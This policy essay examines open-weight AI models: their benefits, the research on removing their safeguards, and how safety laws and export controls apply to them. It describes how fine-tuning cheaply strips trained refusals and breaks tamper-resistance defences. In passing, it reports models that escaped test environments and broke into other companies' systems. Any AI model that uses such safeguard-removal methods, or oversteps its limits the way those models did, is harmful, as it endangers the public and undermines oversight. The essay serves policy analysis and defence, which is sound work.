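The easiest benefit to measure is lower cost. One long attack on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On short tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. These prices let a security team search far more code, but attackers benefit from them too.

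*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models that were cheaper and at least as good. These savings depend on open models remaining close competitors, which they have not always been. On a set of four benchmarks, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives Meta's Llama 2 a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It finds that DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024.

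Defenders also gain from open models. All of GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The Epoch researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Z.ai also offers a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and nobody else seems to have measured this convincingly.

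The benefits for privacy and research are harder to measure. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient records to another company, and the provider can't change or discontinue the model. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. This research matters especially for misalignment, because outsiders can examine an open model's internal calculations without its developer's permission.

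Most of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A hospital can summarise records with a model that is a year old, and researchers can learn a lot from a small one. Restricting a few models with proven hacking ability would therefore preserve most of the gains in privacy and research, and probably many of the savings. Defence is the main exception, because a small software company that wants to find its flaws before criminals do needs a model about as good as theirs.

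## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A legislator who wants the benefits of open models without the misuse might let developers publish any model that has safeguards. But if anyone can remove the safeguards for a few dollars, that rule achieves little, and the government has to limit how capable a published model may be or stop its release. How well safeguards hold up depends on the kind. People can easily remove a model's trained refusals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works much better in biology, at least in small models, but has so far done little to prevent help with hacking.

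### Refusals

A developer can publish a filter program alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Other safeguards do little to prevent dangerous behavior. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

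Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to avoid. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 open-weight models in up to nine ways and scored each result from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because some heavily modified models agreed to everything but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack that met this condition pushed the harm score above 0.74. These models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but OpenAI cut the refusal rate of its much larger gpt-oss to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities.

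Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning costs little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most users don't have to pay even that, because one skilled person can upload the modified model for everyone else. 10a Labs found thousands of such uploads. Refusals therefore have to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the result, and the average user's lack of skill offers little protection.

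Refusals still stop people who act on impulse and never look for an uncensored version, and they give a company building a customer service bot a reasonable starting point. A law could require them without much burden, but it couldn't treat them as a reason to allow the publication of a model that would be dangerous without them.

### Weights that resist modification

Researchers have tried to make refusals last by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the attacks fail. Papers proposing such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one step can use several examples, but outsiders have repeatedly broken defences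 that looked strong in the original papers.

In 2024, for example, Tamirisa and colleagues published a defence called TAR. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams then found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. Hossain and colleagues later broke the safeguards on the hardened model that TAR's developers had released, and on four versions of Llama 3 that used other defences.

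Work on the idea continues, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). But Casper and colleagues doubt that any defence of this kind can be permanent. They argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make the attack expensive. Raising the price from $50 to $500,000 would stop hobbyists and greatly reduce the number of people who could upload a modified copy for others, but no published defence has come close to such an increase.

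### Keeping the knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain a great deal of information about it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that information. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small classifier model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

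In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly broke those added defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge, which is useful for the many people who adapt models with no bad intentions.

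The ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect obtaining the training text to be the harder part. The dataset they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would probably require more expertise to assemble. That would stop most amateurs but not a state weapons programme, and once someone had compiled and leaked such a collection, amateurs could use it too.

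The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information when asking the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. An agent with web access could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of a topic, prevented the models from using the passages, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

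Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without the model. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical sources, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that never learned virology would be less useful to an attacker doing research, even with access to the whole internet. They knew of no study that had tested this directly on large models.

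The *Deep Ignorance* results also call for caution because the models were weak by current standards and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for a laboratory project. Filtering also seems to remove facts better than attitudes. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not durably refuse to produce it, probably because being rude takes no specialised knowledge.

The amount of filtering matters too. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction, and found that the reduction had no substantial effect on biology scores. This is probably because the model could learn most of the same facts from the remaining half. Both OpenAI's filtering and O'Brien's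 would satisfy a law that merely required developers to filter their data, though only O'Brien's made a clear difference.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

A developer can remove most knowledge of virology from a model and still sell it to accountants and programmers. Removing hacking skills is harder because they draw on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. For example, fixing a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program could go wrong.

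Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 provides the best evidence so far. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model steadily improved at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

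Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

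The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57 points the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from better general programming, knowledge K3 already had, or security material that Moonshot missed. The experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had learned in its own pre-training. A developer who excluded security material from the start might get a model that is much worse at hacking, though perhaps also worse at programming.

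The effort did weaken the model, doubling the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. By its own count it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. But one developer's restraint has little effect when attackers can download a stronger hacking model from a competitor, as they can from DeepSeek.

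Moonshot ran this test itself, but AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro support the main conclusion that a great deal of hacking ability remained. Moonshot's test also leaves out an attacker's obvious next move, training the released model on public security material. Whether that would cheaply recover the lost 9.5 points is unknown, and it matters more to a regulator than the original cut.

### Testing the model an attacker would build

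When OpenAI tested harmful copies of gpt-oss in 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

Researchers made one version of a model that no longer refused requests. They trained a second to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, using a web browser and data partly built by experts. They trained a third on 264 hacking exercises. They didn't release any of the three.

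One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline. A regulator who tested only the released model would have concluded that it had no ability in this area. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The version modified for hacking improved very little, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints.

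The modified models mostly scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests, but the biology version scored about the same as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability even after this training. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

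The test had gaps, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. They did not feed the filtered documents back into the model. Their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers used simple tools where a patient attacker might have built better ones. So the result is closer to a good estimate of the worst case than to an upper limit. OpenAI also chose the attacker, ran the attack and decided whether the result was acceptable.

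Few other developers have reported such tests before release. Casper and colleagues, who mainly surveyed models from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had done so. The closest equivalent from 2026 appears to be Moonshot's comparison, which measured what its filter removed but not how much of that an attacker could restore.

### What a regulator could require

A sensible rule would require the developer of a very capable model to test a deliberately modified copy before publishing the weights. Tests of the released model alone are misleading, and Casper and colleagues warn that they also encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. Testing the modified copy removes that incentive, because developers get credit for a filter that keeps knowledge out of the model but not for refusals that can be removed in an afternoon.

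The rule would need to specify how hard the tester must try. In its model card, OpenAI calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". That is a good principle, but a developer could satisfy it with an attack too weak to prove anything. A regulator could instead specify two attackers, say an amateur with $1,000 and a skilled team with $1 million. If only the team can make the model dangerous, the remaining risk depends on whether such a team would share its work. The test should also give the model web access and relevant documents, since filtering fails under those conditions. And it should measure what the model can do, because a damaged model that complies with every request is not much of a threat.

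Someone other than the developer should check the result. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework. They propose a common system in which developers may release a model more openly if they demonstrate more safety. Government institutes already have some of the necessary skills. But an independent tester would need secure access to the weights before publication, which developers may resist. The modified copies would also have to be kept secure afterwards.

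The strongest objection to requiring such tests is their cost. Moonshot or OpenAI can afford a million-dollar test, but a university can't, and it would be absurd to require one for each of the many thousands of small adaptations on Hugging Face. The duty should therefore fall on developers whose models are near the frontier in a dangerous field, and perhaps on anyone who substantially increases such a model's dangerous abilities. Cheaper automated tests could screen the rest. Hossain and colleagues have published their tools for this purpose, but these mainly measure whether refusals survive.

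Releasing a model in stages could also help. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for 12 days before it published the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases because a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Twelve days is probably too short for a thorough attack on a three-trillion-parameter model, but a few weeks might be enough.

The model should also pass by some margin, because the weights stay public while methods of attack improve. If it fails, adding more refusals would not change the result, but the developer can filter the data and train again, publish a weaker model, or keep the weights private.

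## Can open-weight developers comply with AI safety laws?

A developer can test a model and publish the results whether or not it plans to release the weights. After release, it can't shut down, update or monitor the copies on other people's computers. Its ability to comply with a duty therefore depends largely on when the duty applies. Most duties in the safety laws in force in California and the European Union apply before or at release, and an open-weight developer can meet nearly all of those. The laws do much less about modified copies that other people upload afterward.

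### SB 1047 and the off switch

The fear that safety laws would make open release illegal comes mainly from California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Meta's largest open model in summer 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and would have been exempt.

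Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics read an early draft as requiring this for every copy, which no publisher of weights could do. In June, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, narrowed the duty to training and to copies "controlled by a developer". A company that published its weights would have needed to be able to switch off its own chatbot, but not copies run by others. The amended bill gave developers no power to shut down downloaded copies, but the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued in August that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on open models, for fear of losing what they had downloaded. The bill did require operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

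Another clause would have affected open release much more. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers' tests had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A developer therefore could not have relied on the model's refusals alone, and would have had to test a modified copy and find it safe enough.

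### Who answers for a modified copy?

Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of the resulting model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so whoever did it would not have taken over the original developer's duties.

It is less clear that the original developer stayed responsible for such a copy. Read literally, the bill's badly drafted definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Nobody would then be responsible for cheap uncensored copies. The legislature probably meant the opposite, since it told developers to test for this kind of change.

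Under the bill, a developer's liability for misuse of its model depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, and a court could compare its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If it had not taken reasonable care, and people were hurt, property was damaged or public safety was in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, which is $10 million for a model just above the threshold. The penalty for later violations could reach 30%, and damages were added to it. Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but the bill voided any contract term that waived liability under it or passed that liability on to users.

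Wiener kept revising the bill to try to meet the objections. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August 2024. The August amendments added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. They also removed criminal penalties for perjury and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

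Many open-source developers remained opposed because they could still be liable for what strangers did with their models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison is fair for a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, but the bill partly allowed for that by covering only disasters and excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A better objection was that in 2024 nobody could tell a developer how much risk from a modified copy was unreasonable, so a cautious company lawyer would probably have advised against publishing.

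Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) never mentions open source. It mainly objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. This objection still holds, because small models now catch up with the frontier quickly and are the easiest to run unobserved. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That criticism doesn't suit open weights, since a publisher can't know where people will use a downloaded model. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, argues more generally that restrictions on use can't be enforced once an unsafe AI system exists.

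### Transparency laws in California and New York

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The new law kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but left out its shutdown duty, its compulsory audits and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

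California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), clearly applies to open weights, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "modification" and "copying". A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and say how far outsiders took part in them. An open-weight developer can do all of this. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so releasing a model's weights doesn't conflict with that requirement.

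Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They have no duty to look for incidents. In practice, developers that give up control of their models by publishing the weights have less to report. A company with a closed model may find an incident in its own logs, while a developer that publishes weights may have to rely on news reports. Unauthorised modification of the weights also counts as an incident if it leads to death or injury, but this hardly applies to open models because their licences allow anyone to modify them.

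SB 53 handles marginal risk better. It excludes danger from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's open model gives the same ones. This prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next. However, the clause covers only information and not, for example, a model's ability to carry out an attack by itself.

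SB 53 puts no duties on an ordinary person who removes a model's safeguards, because it covers only a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The penalties, up to $1 million according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, are modest for companies of this size. The larger gap is that the law lets a developer publish a model it knows to be dangerous if it is honest about the danger and its own framework allows the release.

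In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that, much like SB 1047, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline makes little difference to an open-weight developer that never learns of the incident.

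California may still widen its definitions. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds by 1 January 2027, after considering the views of the open-source community and others.

### The European exemption and where it ends

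The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers that put a model on the market, which the Act calls providers, must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask for separate permission. Llama's licence requires large companies to ask for permission, so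 it would fail this test, while the MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 would pass. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are compulsory for all developers.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per token for each active parameter (many large models use only some of their parameters for each token). R1's underlying model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations, so it would lose the European exemption but stay well below California's threshold.

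The provider of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission, test the model with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, adapts some of these duties to open release. Signatories must protect the weights from theft only until they publish or delete them. But their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit the way they distribute the model. If signatories take this seriously, they can't rely only on the model refusing harmful requests, so the EU comes closer than California to requiring tests of a modified copy.

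It regulates people who modify models much more loosely. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, or one four-millionth of the original training compute. The threshold spares thousands of harmless hobbyists and small companies paperwork they could not manage, but because compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, it also exempts nearly everyone who makes uncensored models.

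Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recital to the Act says early notice is especially important for models planned for open release, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly used any of these powers on an open-weight model, so it is unknown what it would accept as a recall of one.

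### One release under two laws

Suppose Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it has promised, in both California and the EU, and training took 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. Meta would have all the duties under SB 53 because its revenue is far above $500 million, and the licence it chooses couldn't exempt it in Europe.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Can Meta meet it? |
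|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | None before release | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or knowing it will | Yes |
| Assess risks | Follow its own framework and summarise the results | Test the model, including with adversarial attacks | Yes, before release |
| Reduce risks | As its own framework provides | Reduce systemic risks | Only with safeguards that survive modification, or if the model is safe enough without them |
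| Publish information | Transparency report and framework | Training-data summary | Yes |
| Inform others | Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes |
| Secure the weights | Until release | Until release, under the code of practice | Yes |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Without undue delay | Only those it learns about |
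| Withdraw the model | None | If the Commission orders it | Only from its own services and download pages |

Meta can comply with SB 53 in full. In Europe, it has difficulty reducing the model's risks and withdrawing the model. Reducing the risks properly would ease both difficulties, because a model that stays fairly harmless after a determined attack on its safeguards is unlikely to need withdrawing. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

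Regulators might learn little about incidents involving open-weight models. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had got onto the internet through a configuration error during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. If a downloaded copy of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, did the same to a hospital's supplier but hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, even if Meta heard about it. Europe's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to property. But Meta would hear about the incident only if the supplier worked out which model had broken in and somebody told Meta.

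The result also depends heavily on the assumed compute. At 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not apply to Muse Spark 1.2, while Meta's European duties would stay the same. Meta could also try to avoid the European rules by withholding the model from the EU, as it did with some Llama models, whose licences excluded European users. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead.

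### A federal review that leaves out open weights

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The only enacted statute in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, concerns sexual images published without the subject's consent. For frontier models, the government relies on the voluntary security review that President Trump set up in June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

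Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention open weights, but it disclaims any licensing requirement for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the detailed framework excluded open models. The version that companies saw on 4 August defined a covered model as closed-source and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open weights. The people most affected had little chance to comment, because open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House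 had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

The exclusion makes little sense on compliance grounds. A review before release is one of the easiest duties for an open-weight developer to meet, because it still has sole control of the model. The review is also more valuable for an open model, because a closed one can be corrected after release. A better explanation is that a voluntary scheme would miss the strongest open models anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says the scheme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But this doesn't explain why Meta or Amazon should be left out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned in July that a voluntary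 review could have gaps if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it "does not make any sense" to test Muse Spark 1.1 rigorously and exempt Muse Spark 1.2 because Meta plans to publish it. This is right, but one supporting argument is weak. MacCarthy says people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. However, a company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the training data and close the account, and distillation produces a different and often weaker model. Safeguards are easier to remove from open weights, which is a reason to review a modified copy rather than skip the review.

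### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the shutdown duty at the federal level. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Companies that ignore an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu was thinking of closed models, and he blamed recent hacks on "advanced closed-weight models" in an August interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

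The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) fit that purpose. The bill covers a company only if it operates the model itself, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. This excludes developers that only publish weights, but includes those that also sell access, as Moonshot does, if they earn enough from the model. The bill also covers a cloud company that earns that much from running somebody else's open model, which is sensible because the cloud company can switch the model off.

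The Kill Switch Act requires a covered company to be able to "shut down such technology" but doesn't specify whose copies count, whereas SB 1047 limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. A court probably wouldn't demand the impossible, particularly since emergency orders must be proportionate. But with a penalty of $20 million a day, a company that both sells access and publishes weights would want the limit in writing. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, taking into account how developers make weights available. The department could use this power to exempt open releases or to bring their publishers under the law.

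The Great American AI Act is much closer to SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), large developers would publish safety frameworks and reports, and would tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about accidents. They would also undergo audits by organisations licensed by the Center, with penalties of $1 million per violation. An open-weight developer could meet these duties, and an outside auditor could check its claims before it released the weights, which neither SB 53 nor the federal review now does for open models. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating model development. Depending on the final wording, that could prevent a state from passing a new version of SB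 1047.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A developer could comply only by not building such a system, whether or not it planned to publish the weights. Neither this bill nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by early December.

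## Can export controls stop weights from being published?

The bills before Congress would give the government new powers over AI models, but the Commerce Department can already require a licence before technology leaves the country. It first used this power against language models in June 2026, targeting two closed models. A developer that publishes weights from the United States currently needs no licence, because the export rules don't cover most published software and technology. Commerce could probably rewrite the rules to cover a few dangerous models, but it would have little control over models published from China.

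### What counts as an export

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR, which cover everything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a list that gives each sensitive item a code, and most items that aren't on the list can go to most countries without a licence.

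The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner, so emailing a file to Toronto counts. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person, even inside the United States, counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident. If a laboratory in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the code to India.

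The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, and it requires a "release", meaning that a foreign person inspects or receives something that reveals the technology or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog post, cites BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that merely having potential access to technology is not one.

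BIS can impose a licence requirement on everyone by adding an item to its list. It can also send one company an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. Before 2026 it had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### The published exclusion

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough, as is submitting a paper, dataset or algorithm to a journal with the intention that it will be made public if accepted.

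A model that anyone can download under the MIT licence easily qualifies for the exclusion. A developer that approved each downloader individually, or forbade them to share the file, probably could not rely on it. It is less clear whether a model qualifies under a licence like Stable Diffusion's, whose conditions apply to every copy.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, a rule left over from the controls of the 1990s. Since 2020, a file posted online has also stayed under the EAR if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

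The exception for guns is the closest model for a control on weights, because it covers a digital file that people want for what it does. It also shows that Commerce can still control an item after it is published. BIS states in the regulations that they describe how much of its legal authority it has used, not the limits of that authority. The exclusion for published material is therefore largely a policy choice, and Commerce could narrow it with another exception.

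### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written one rule that specifically covers weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It came out days before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose to control weights because the rest of a model is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training.

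Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one. BIS made an exception for organisations based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, provided they took certain security measures. It also exempted American and allied companies from the deemed-export rule for their own staff, so a laboratory could let a foreign researcher in its California office work with the weights. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to American rules. Customers who used a model through an API faced no new restriction.

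BIS left open weights out of its controls. It knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks, citing small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation tools. Open models will pass 10^26 operations if their developers keep scaling up, and their growing hacking ability has weakened the argument that the benefits outweigh the risks.

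Two further provisions tied the control on closed models to the progress of open ones. A closed model needed no licence if it was less capable than the best published model, since there would be no point in stealing its weights when better ones were free. With open models only months behind, this would confine the control to the newest closed models. The rule also exempted published models that had been trained further, provided the extra training stayed below a limit of at least 2 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule would not have covered uncensored models even if their makers kept the weights private.

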